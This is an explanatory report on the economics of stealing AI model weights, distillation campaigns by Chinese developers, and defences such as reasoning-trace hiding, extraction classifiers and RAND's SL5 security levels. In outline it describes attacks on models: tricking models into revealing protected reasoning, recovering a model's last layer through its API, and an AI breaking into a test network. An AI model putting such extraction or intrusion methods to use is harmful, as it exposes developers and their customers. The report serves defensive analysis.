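Spending is now much higher. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025, including the cost of serving customers, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Of the nearly $10 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026, more than $6 billion probably went on research, training and other work. That money supported several models, but a company trying to match the leaders from scratch would still have to budget for billions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions.

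### The thief's balance

Copying the result is cheap by comparison. A 1-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection, and a drive that holds it costs a few hundred dollars at most. The thief's gain is roughly:

Gain = development cost avoided + value of unrestricted use − cost of the theft − cost of running the model − chance of being caught × loss if caught

Someone who steals a model can use it without anyone logging their prompts, refusing their requests or closing their account. They can also train it further to remove its safeguards, or study how it works. Most of the effort of the theft goes into getting to the file, for example by hacking the developer or recruiting an insider.

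The first term applies in full only to a thief who would otherwise have developed an equally good model. A hospital that stole Claude would never have spent billions of dollars developing one, so it would save only the price of its best legal alternative, which is either access to the same model or an open-weight model that is free to download.

### A one-terabyte example

Suppose someone steals a model with a trillion weights stored in eight bits each. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but this is the size of Mistral Large 4. Running the 1-terabyte model requires at least eight B200s, which rent for about $39,000 to $50,000 a month at autumn 2026 rates of $6.75 to $8.50 per GPU-hour.

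At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, the same money would buy 2 to 2.5 billion tokens, or 750 to 940 tokens per second day and night. At Fable 5.1's price of $50, it would buy 300 to 380 tokens per second. A thief who needs fewer tokens than that would pay less as a customer. Summarising the hospital's 1,000 letters a day with Fable costs $426 a month, so the hospital would have to summarise more than 90,000 letters a day before a stolen copy saved it money.

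The server could produce enough tokens if it were kept busy. Each B200 reads about 8 terabytes per second, so eight of them read the whole model in about 16 milliseconds. At that ideal speed, and ignoring the key-value cache, a thief would match the Opus price with 12 to 15 requests always in progress. If the server ran at a fifth of the ideal speed, as in Epoch AI's benchmark comparison, the thief would need about 60 to 75 requests in progress.

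The rent could also be higher, because a thief who wants to stay anonymous and may have to abandon the servers suddenly is unlikely to sign a long contract. Even Anthropic pays "significantly more" for computing power at short notice (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

A thief who already owns a suitable idle server would pay about $1,800 a month for electricity to run it, assuming it draws as much power as one with B300s. The thief would then break even with Opus at only 35 tokens per second. But if the thief could have rented the server out, using it for the stolen model means giving up that income.

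### How quickly a stolen model loses value

Other developers soon catch up with any model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the four-month lag of open-weight models at eight points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A thief who stole the best closed model would therefore have a better model than the free ones for about four months. Renting the server for that long costs $158,000 to $199,000, and after that the thief would be paying the same rate to run a model no better than a free one.

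The lead lasts longer in some fields. In October 2026, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Someone who stole a model before its release would also have a longer lead.

Reproducing a model also gets cheaper over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

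Cost of reproducing a model after t months = original training cost × 0.5^(t ÷ 8)

By this formula, repeating a $490 million training run would cost $245 million after eight months and $173 million after a year, even if GPU prices stayed the same. The trend may have changed since 2023, but a laboratory that steals an old model still saves much less than the developer originally paid.

Buying access also gets cheaper. According to Nolan, Anthropic said price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

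### Which thieves would gain?

A rival laboratory could avoid the most development cost by stealing a model, though less than the leader's spending suggests. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth as much on research computing as OpenAI. Denain and Wu explain that a follower can learn from publications and rumours, train on a leading model's outputs, or concentrate on what others have shown to be possible. If so, followers should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their budget on final runs. These three companies are weak evidence for that explanation, because Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's when its video models are excluded, which lowers it from 23% to about 12%.

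A laboratory that stole a model could gain months of progress. It could retrain the model and sell the result as its own, or use the model to generate training data without quotas or bans. Selling it is risky because outsiders can sometimes recognise a model under another name, as one developer did with the Moonshot model inside Cursor's Composer 2. If, for example, the theft saved a laboratory $100 million but discovery would cost it $500 million in lawsuits and lost customers, a 20% chance of being caught would cancel the saving. Studying the weights privately would be harder to detect.

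A state has less to fear from courts and may be unable to buy what it wants. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns investors that new American rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China. Secrecy is another reason for a state to steal a model. An intelligence service that planned hacking operations through an API would reveal its targets to the provider. If it ran a stolen model on its own servers, it could keep the targets secret and remove any safeguards that got in the way.

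Criminal groups also want a model without refusals or logs, but they have easier ways to get one. They can use a stolen API key until the provider blocks it, or download an open-weight model and cheaply train it to stop refusing. Stolen weights would give them a lead of perhaps half a year in hacking ability. Few groups would find that worth the effort of breaking into a leading laboratory when they can make money from easier targets. A group that did get in might gain more by selling the weights or demanding a ransom, neither of which requires running the model.

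A reseller would need a lot of customers. If it offered the stolen model at half the price of Opus, it would have to sell 3.9 to 5 billion output tokens a month from each server to cover the rent. A server running at ideal speed with 64 requests always in progress could produce nearly 11 billion, but if it produced only a fifth of that, about 2 billion, the reseller would lose money. The reseller would also have to advertise, which would help the developer find it. A dishonest reseller could instead run a cheap open-weight model under a famous name, which requires no break-in and much less hardware.

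Stealing a model makes no sense for an ordinary company. The company would still have to pay for server rental and engineers, would receive no updates, and would depend on every employee who knew about the theft to keep quiet. Even a company with enough traffic to keep the server fully used could legally run Kimi K3 instead.

### Do chip shortages protect developers?

Stolen weights are useless without GPUs. According to Almazora, Anthropic expects the availability of computing power to be the main limit on future demand for advanced AI. A thief would face the same shortage. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A thief could rent from one of the cloud companies, but would have to hide their identity and what the servers were running.

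How much the shortage matters depends on what the thief wants to do. Suppose a state wanted to generate a billion output tokens a day for hacking or intelligence work. If each server handled 64 requests at once, the state would need about 3 to 15 servers like the one in the example, or at most 120 GPUs. Export controls could make the GPUs more expensive, but a determined government could probably obtain them.

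A public service is much harder to supply. Giving each of 100 million people 10,000 tokens a day would take a trillion tokens a day. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's service in early 2025, that would require about 11,000 GPUs. A country short of chips would have to take those GPUs from other work. The shortage therefore limits theft for mass commercial use more than theft for espionage or cyberattacks.

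Free open-weight models reduce what almost anyone would gain by stealing a model, but this depends on developers continuing to publish them. If China kept its most sensitive models for domestic use, as its emerging policy suggests, the best free models available elsewhere could fall further behind the models worth stealing. A stolen model would then stay valuable for longer.

### Stealing know-how

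Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that developers need to protect "algorithmic insights" as well as model weights. These are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new model design, a method of cleaning training data or a way to run a finished model faster. A stolen technique doesn't give the thief a working model straight away, as stolen weights do, but a laboratory can apply it to every model it builds afterwards.

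The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers to train a model. Someone who had learned the method before it was published would not have had a model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained.

A stolen technique is worth more to a thief who spends more on training. A technique that halves the computing power needed for a final training run would save about $240 million a year for a laboratory with OpenAI's 2024 spending on final runs, and about $16 million for one with MiniMax's. A criminal group that trains no models would save nothing, though it might sell the technique to someone who does.

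Know-how could be worth more to a laboratory than these savings suggest. The three companies spent about 80% to 90% of their research computing on work other than final runs, and much of that work is testing which ideas succeed. A thief who learned the results could skip many of the experiments.

Know-how is also harder to guard than weights, which a developer can keep on a few secure servers. Techniques exist in code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and the report identifies 44 ways they could leak. Some of the most valuable techniques, including the attention mechanism that today's language models use, are simple enough to explain in a conversation. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even the least capable attackers could often exploit careless talk and other human weaknesses.

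There is a convincing case that rival laboratories and states that train their own models would gain from stealing one, though nobody knows how much. The report relies on the judgement of 20 experts and does not try to measure the damage from any particular theft. Some techniques stay valuable for years, while competitors discover others independently within weeks. Stealing weights also overlaps with stealing techniques, because the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

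### Stealing weights or training on answers

Distillation, which uses only a model's answers, requires no break-in. The table compares it with the two kinds of theft.

| | Stolen weights | Distillation | Stolen know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the copier gets it | Hacking or an insider | Questions sent through the API | Hacking, an insider or a conversation |
| What the copier gets | The exact model | An imitation, strongest on the subjects of the questions | Methods for building models |
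| What the copier still needs | Servers large enough for the original | A base model, a training run and servers | Data, researchers and full training runs |
| Can the developer stop it? | Not once the file is copied | Partly, by blocking accounts early | Not once the secret is out |

Distillation is cheap. According to Anthropic, as cited by Denain and Wu, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, 13 million answers would cost about $260,000 at the current Opus price, not counting input. That is about 0.2% of MiniMax's yearly spending on research computing. The company doing the copying also has to pay for training, but if it already builds models, it has the staff and equipment.

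Someone who steals a model's weights gets everything the model can do, including abilities that its safeguards normally hide. Distillation, which trains a new model on answers collected from the original, produces a less complete copy that may do badly on anything those answers didn't cover. Both kinds of copy are permanent, but they fall behind as the original developer releases better models.

Distillation has an advantage over even a perfect theft because the distiller can choose a much smaller model to train, while the stolen terabyte needs a large server unless the thief compresses it. If a company needs only one skill, such as summarising letters, it could train a 31-billion-weight model for the task and run it on a single H100.

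## How are models copied through the ordinary customer interface?

Distillation needs only a model's answers, which anyone with an account can buy. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and the method has many other legitimate uses. Disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model without permission. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and three US government agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale. There is good evidence that it happened, but outsiders can't tell how much it helped the companies involved.

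### From questions to a trained model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from an industry group of leading AI developers, calls the original model the "teacher" and the model that learns from it the "student". Suppose the hospital has permission to train Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model, on summaries written by a much larger one.

The hospital first chooses the prompts. It might take 20,000 old letters from all its departments, because a student trained only on heart patients would probably do badly on skin diseases. It then sends the letters to the teacher and saves the summaries, which total about 2.4 million tokens. Next, it filters out any summaries that omit a medicine or get a dose wrong. Programmers can automate this step by running the teacher's code, and mathematicians can do so by comparing the teacher's final answer with a known one.

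The last step is training. The software gives the student model each letter as input and adjusts the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce the teacher's summary.

Training loss = −average of ln(probability the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer)

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, that token contributes 2.3 to the average. If training raises the probability to 80%, the token contributes 0.22. In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. The student learns more from each example this way, but most providers return only the text or a few of the probabilities.

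A distiller can also have the teacher score several of the student's answers to a question, then train the student further to write answers more like the high-scoring ones. CNAS points out that a distiller can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many. Some developers encourage customers to distil their models, and OpenAI, for example, sells tools for this.

### What the student learns

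Distillation can transfer difficult skills with surprisingly few examples. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek described training smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a US mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it solved 47%. R1 was DeepSeek's own model, so the experiment involved no copying from a rival.

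The examples taught the student so much partly because they included R1's reasoning, the intermediate steps it wrote before each answer. A student can learn a method from these steps and use it on other problems, but it can learn little from a final answer such as "42". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found in its own experiments that distilled models could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects.

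The student doesn't get the teacher's weights or design, and it may not learn facts missing from the collected answers. The Frontier Model Forum says the student's abilities depend partly on how many answers the distiller obtains and how much computing power the distiller has for training. The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards. If the distiller asks only for computer code, the training data will contain few examples of the teacher refusing dangerous requests, so the student has little chance to learn when to refuse.

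### Recovering one layer exactly

An older line of research tried to recover a model's actual weights through the API. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which showed how to recover the last layer of some commercial models. This layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

Scores = last-layer weights × internal numbers

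If a model computes scores for 50,000 possible tokens from only 2,048 internal numbers, the scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways. By collecting more than 2,048 sets of scores, the researchers could count the internal numbers and recover the last layer's weights, up to an unknown mixing of its inputs. This cost less than $20 each for two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. The researchers also found how many internal numbers GPT-3.5 Turbo uses and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

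The researchers told the affected companies before publishing. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs, and OpenAI stopped customers from combining two features that the attack needed, one for adjusting the scores of chosen tokens and one for reading their probabilities. Customers who had used the two together for ordinary work lost that option. The attack never produced a working model, because it can recover only the last of the model's many layers. Distillation does produce a usable model, though it recovers no weights.

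### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. MiniMax sent most of the traffic and concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

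Anthropic's September report covered more companies and much more traffic. Z.ai appears under its other name, Zhipu.

| Company | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
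| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | – | No count |

The September figures probably overstate the amount of training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed its answers off as their own models' work. Moonshot saved some of those exchanges for training, but perhaps not all.

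Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in MiniMax's case, a match with the dates on its public product plans. Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records, and it has an interest as a competitor and a supporter of export controls. But other companies have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written software to collect answers from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

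SenseTime got some of its examples from data vendors. Companies that gave people access to Claude had logged their users' conversations and sold them. If a hospital used such a company, its patients' letters could end up in another company's training data.

### What did the answers cost?

Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges in the February account contained 2,000 output tokens at $15 per million:

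16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

32,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $480,000

The total of $480,000 is about a thousandth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. DeepSeek's share would be $4,500. The real bills may have been higher, because coding agents send long prompts. If each exchange also used 10,000 input tokens, priced at a fifth of the output rate, the total would double to $960,000. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost about $4.5 million for output alone.

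A single round of training on the answers would cost even less. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token, three times as many as running the model. For a student model with 37 billion active weights, as in DeepSeek-V3, one pass through 32 billion tokens would take about 5,000 hours on an H100 working at 40% of its rated speed, or about $14,000 at $2.74 an hour. Real projects repeat the training and add trial-and-error stages that cost far more. They also need a good base model, which is the expensive part for a company that wants to compete with the leaders.

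### The joint advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work.

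The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but they don't publish the evidence needed to check it. The scale alone is weak support. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, more than 400 times the 32 billion tokens estimated for all three companies in Anthropic's February account. Counting tokens may understate the value of good examples in the later stages of training. But DeepSeek also needed techniques to build V3 that it could not have learned from a model's answers, such as how to compress the key-value cache.

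Some details in the advisory are also inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the twelve models came out later, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and GPT-5 in August. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but that would not explain Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September, after the period the agencies give.

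The advisory's section on Moonshot raises similar doubts. Its list of distilled models includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Two days after the advisory, Anthropic reported that only one of its distillation cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt to distil Fable it describes is Zhipu's, which Zhipu abandoned. The agencies may know of activity that Anthropic missed or left out, but these problems make the advisory a poor source on which models were trained on which others' outputs. Anthropic's reports are better evidence that the campaigns took place.

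China's commerce ministry replied the next day. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run Global Times, that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to hold back Chinese companies. In July, it had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

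The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the agencies accept that it is generally legitimate. But the main American complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of service, and the ministry's reported reply doesn't address either. An American company that trains on the answers of a Chinese open-weight model usually has the developer's permission, depending on the licence.

### How much does distillation help?

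*Just Security* notes that a campaign's benefit is hard to measure from outside because it depends on the skill targeted, the student model's design and how well the company uses the data. The specialist newsletter Interconnects has made rough estimates for the companies in the February account. Its *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged that DeepSeek's use of Claude would have a negligible effect on its V4 model and was probably the work of a small team, but that Moonshot's and MiniMax's use was much broader.

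That judgement of DeepSeek may no longer hold. In July, Anthropic counted about 860,000 exchanges a day from the company, so each day's exchanges were more than five times the total in the February report. Some were customers' requests, but the difference is too large to ignore.

In an Anthropic experiment reported in 许超's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore made copying less effective, but the summaries still produced a capable student. OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact reasoning in tests of cybersecurity skills, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

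Distillation probably saves trailing companies months of work on particular skills, especially coding and tool use. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of what these companies do has much less support.

### How developers defend their models

Developers start by checking who opens an account. Anthropic asks some customers to prove their identity, for example if their account seems to operate from a country the company doesn't serve, and bans customers who don't provide proof. In February it also tightened checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, which fraudsters had often exploited. These applicants are also the least likely to have company paperwork ready. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

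Developers also look for unusual traffic. Tens of thousands of nearly identical requests from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one skill, suggest that someone is building a training set, even if each request, such as one to analyse some data, is harmless by itself. Anthropic tries to trace such accounts to a single organisation so it can act against all of them together. 新智元 reports that OpenAI does the same and has banned thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts in a week.

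Sharing information helps because distillers move to whichever model is easiest to copy. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's cyber abilities and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker. Anthropic now shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities, and the three US agencies recommend that gateways join in. But if one company mistakes an honest customer for a distiller, others could refuse that customer too.

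OpenAI and Anthropic also defend against copying by showing customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Distillers have tried to trick models into outputting the full reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes one such effort that began in early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or reaching stored conversations.

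In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described several layers of protection. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI used its own attackers in this test, so determined outsiders may do better.

Finally, a provider can alter its model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a method that works as the model, called the teacher, chooses each token. When several tokens would serve the customer about equally well, the method favours those that would least help a student, meaning a model trained on the teacher's answers. A setting controls how much answer quality the provider gives up to make the student worse. In the paper's example, the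 teacher scored 72% on a general knowledge test and an ordinary student scored 52%. Making the teacher's choices more random lowered its own score by about four points and hardly affected the student, so the provider needs a more targeted method. Existing methods often make the teacher noticeably worse as well.

### Anthropic's October measures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported that new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives a narrower measure, the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted. The figure can cover only the campaigns Anthropic knows about, and distillers can still collect ordinary answers. The reduction still matters if full reasoning is as valuable as the company's experiment suggests.

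许 describes three groups of measures. The first restricts access to reasoning. On Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after 31 August can't edit the conversation that led up to the model's reasoning. Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organisation that made a request to Sonnet 5.5 can reuse the resulting reasoning. The second is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The third deters repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by its most accurate safeguards.

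Anthropic also gives up revenue by refusing to sell to distillers. It says the lost sales were meaningful and involved trillions of tokens. At Opus 5.5 prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $4 million if all were input and $20 million if all were output. Even ten trillion would bring in at most $200 million, about 1% of the company's third-quarter revenue. A smaller provider with idle GPUs might be less willing to turn away a large customer.

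### What honest customers pay

Because most customers aren't distillers, even a classifier with a false-positive rate below 0.1% could block many innocent requests for each distiller's request it catches. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from a distiller and the classifier catches 90% of those. Out of a million requests, it would correctly block 900 and wrongly block up to 999, so more than half of the blocked requests could be innocent. If one request in a hundred came from a distiller, the innocent share would be at most about 10%.

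If the 0.1% applied equally to all honest requests, the hospital could lose up to one of its 1,000 summaries a day. It would still pay about 1.4 cents for the blocked request at Fable 5.1's prices. The missing summary matters more, so the hospital's software should detect the failure and pass the letter to a member of staff. The hospital's actual rate is probably much lower, because a request to summarise a letter looks nothing like an attempt to extract reasoning.

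Developers who build agents are affected more, and Anthropic accepts that some have to rewrite their software because they can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation. O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning because customers pay for those tokens and need to see them to find out why an agent went wrong. He admits that a model's written reasoning isn't always reliable, but argues that it often gives the first warning of a problem. A summary may leave out the step that would have warned someone that the agent was about to delete a file.

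Hidden tokens also make bills hard to check. If Fable 5.1 generated 500 hidden tokens for each of the hospital's letters, they would add about $760 a month to a bill of $426, and the hospital would have to trust Anthropic's count.

The three agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter" the answers they send to suspected distillers. For an honest customer suspected by mistake, this is worse than a refusal. A hospital, for example, might pay full price for slightly worse summaries without being told. Providers that follow this advice would need to wrongly suspect very few customers, because those customers wouldn't know to complain.

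### Is it illegal?

Distilling a closed model without permission usually breaks the provider's terms of service. The provider can close the account and may be able to sue, but these measures do little against a company in another country that uses false identities. Ordinary customers should also read the terms before they train even a small in-house model on a provider's answers.

Criminal law is less clear. *Just Security* considers two possible charges in the United States. A prosecutor could allege theft of trade secrets, but would have to persuade a court that answers sold to the public can be secret. A charge of unauthorised computer access may fit better when someone has used fraudulent accounts. Either way, an indictment against people in China would be hard to enforce.

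*Just Security* therefore proposes trade restrictions, beginning with the Entity List, which limits what American companies may export to the organisations on it. To list a company, the US government needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests. If the distillation continued, the government would next cut off the company's access to American cloud computing, and finally impose full sanctions. But listing a company may not stop it. The US listed Zhipu in January 2025, and by October 2026 Zhipu had the best open-weight model for cyber tasks.

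Critics accuse American developers of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on text taken from the internet, often without asking its owners. This makes it harder for them to argue that nobody should train on material without permission, though it doesn't excuse the use of false accounts or stolen payment cards.

### Are the crackdown and chip curbs working?

Two Chinese developers showed signs of delay by late November 2026, according to unnamed people familiar with the companies cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them, Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One source blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective defences against distillation.

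Chip restrictions could cause a longer delay. Since 19 November, American rules have required licences for overseas data centres that use advanced US chips to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the same person said the rules could push the release into early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

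The two policies reinforce each other, since a company that can't copy a skill needs more computing power to develop it. Their timing also makes it hard to tell which one causes a delay. Moonshot's forecast is about chips alone, and the claim about distillation at Z.ai comes from one anonymous person. Large models also often miss their planned dates for other reasons.

Z.ai has also managed to keep releasing models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, Z.ai's own engineering has made up for some of the lost data and chips. Customers would benefit too, because the model's weights would take up only about 375 gigabytes at four bits each and fit on a server with eight H100s.

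## How are model weights protected on servers that answer customers?

The developer of a closed model can keep spare copies of the weights on a disconnected drive, but to sell answers it must load the weights onto servers that exchange text with customers. Even if the developer blocks suspicious accounts, an intruder who controls such a server may be able to read the weights and can hide stolen data among the outgoing answers.

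An influential report by RAND (2024) points out that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a thief has to move a lot of data without anyone noticing. But customers expect the model to be online at all times, which limits how far the developer can isolate it. Hardly anyone needs to read the weights directly, which makes them easier to protect. Customers need only answers, and most other users can work through software that runs the model without letting them copy the weights.

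### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies and six government security specialists, and listed 38 routes an attacker could take to a model's weights. For most routes it looked for proof that someone had used them in a real attack, but it accepted a few that the experts considered likely or knew about from unpublished cases. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led the RAND study, describes routes such as badly configured systems, forgotten extra copies, compromised suppliers and distillation.

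The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker. The scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. RAND also used the five classes to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
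| SL4 | The leading state hacking organisations, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same organisations, in most of their top-priority operations |

Outsiders have little evidence about which level each laboratory meets. In a conference talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who helps lead an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, said no laboratory had stated its level publicly. Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have some SL4 measures, and that others were much further behind. Thiergart also said some laboratories still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

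The same month, Anthropic announced new protections against sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, including limits on outgoing data. By that description, the company was aiming for roughly SL3. It did not claim it could stop the most capable states.

### Break-ins are getting cheaper

Because the levels describe attackers, a developer has to add protections as attackers improve to stay at the same level. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, on all 12 attempts without human help. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not planted a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute put the median cost at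 $168.

The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A leading laboratory probably also defends its model servers better than an ordinary company defends its office network. But at $168 an attempt, an attacker could try 100 times for $16,800. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

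Safeguards on the closed model give defenders some time. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind at cyber tasks, attackers could run a similarly skilled model without safeguards by about mid-2027. RAND's experts rated attackers in 2024, when a group needed many skilled people to attempt what a model can now do for the price of a hotel room.

### A draft standard for the highest level

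*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what SL5 would require. It is a preliminary draft, written with security staff from AI laboratories and former government officials. The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

Under the draft, the developer keeps its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in "weight enclaves" on that network, each inside a single building. Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, and programmers can't write or try out code there. Special hardware limits how much data can leave, and anyone who needs to move more must carry it out on an encrypted drive. At least two cleared people must be present in the secure area at all times, and they may not bring in wireless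 devices.

The draft doesn't allow any part of this network to be open to the public, so servers that answer ordinary customers can't comply with it. According to the draft, laboratories will probably use the protected models mainly for their own research, including research that AI carries out automatically. A developer could still serve customers by keeping its newest model inside the protected network and selling access to an older one on ordinary servers. The older model would have weaker protection, but a thief would gain less by stealing it.

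The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the aim as activating SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so. That requires laboratories to start work on the buildings and chips years earlier. NIST, the US government's standards agency, is working on the subject too, but its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), also a draft, offers only basic recommendations.

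### A data centre built only to answer requests

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a building that only runs finished models and could serve at least some users at SL5. It uses data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. Requests enter through one diode and answers leave through another, so nobody outside can open an ordinary two-way connection to a machine inside. Diodes don't filter content, so the operator still has to limit or check the answers. The design also divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses mathematical proofs to verify the most important components.

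Such a centre is unsuitable for most customers because it has limited connectivity, fixed software and few people allowed inside. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Comer and Young (2026) describe similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides about protecting an AI data centre from a state. They accepted delayed answers and intermittent service, and concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". A hospital could use such a service to summarise the day's letters overnight, but not to help a doctor during an appointment.

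RAND says proven technology is enough to build these centres today. It advises interested organisations to start detailed design and prototyping, so the centres' real cost and speed are still unknown.

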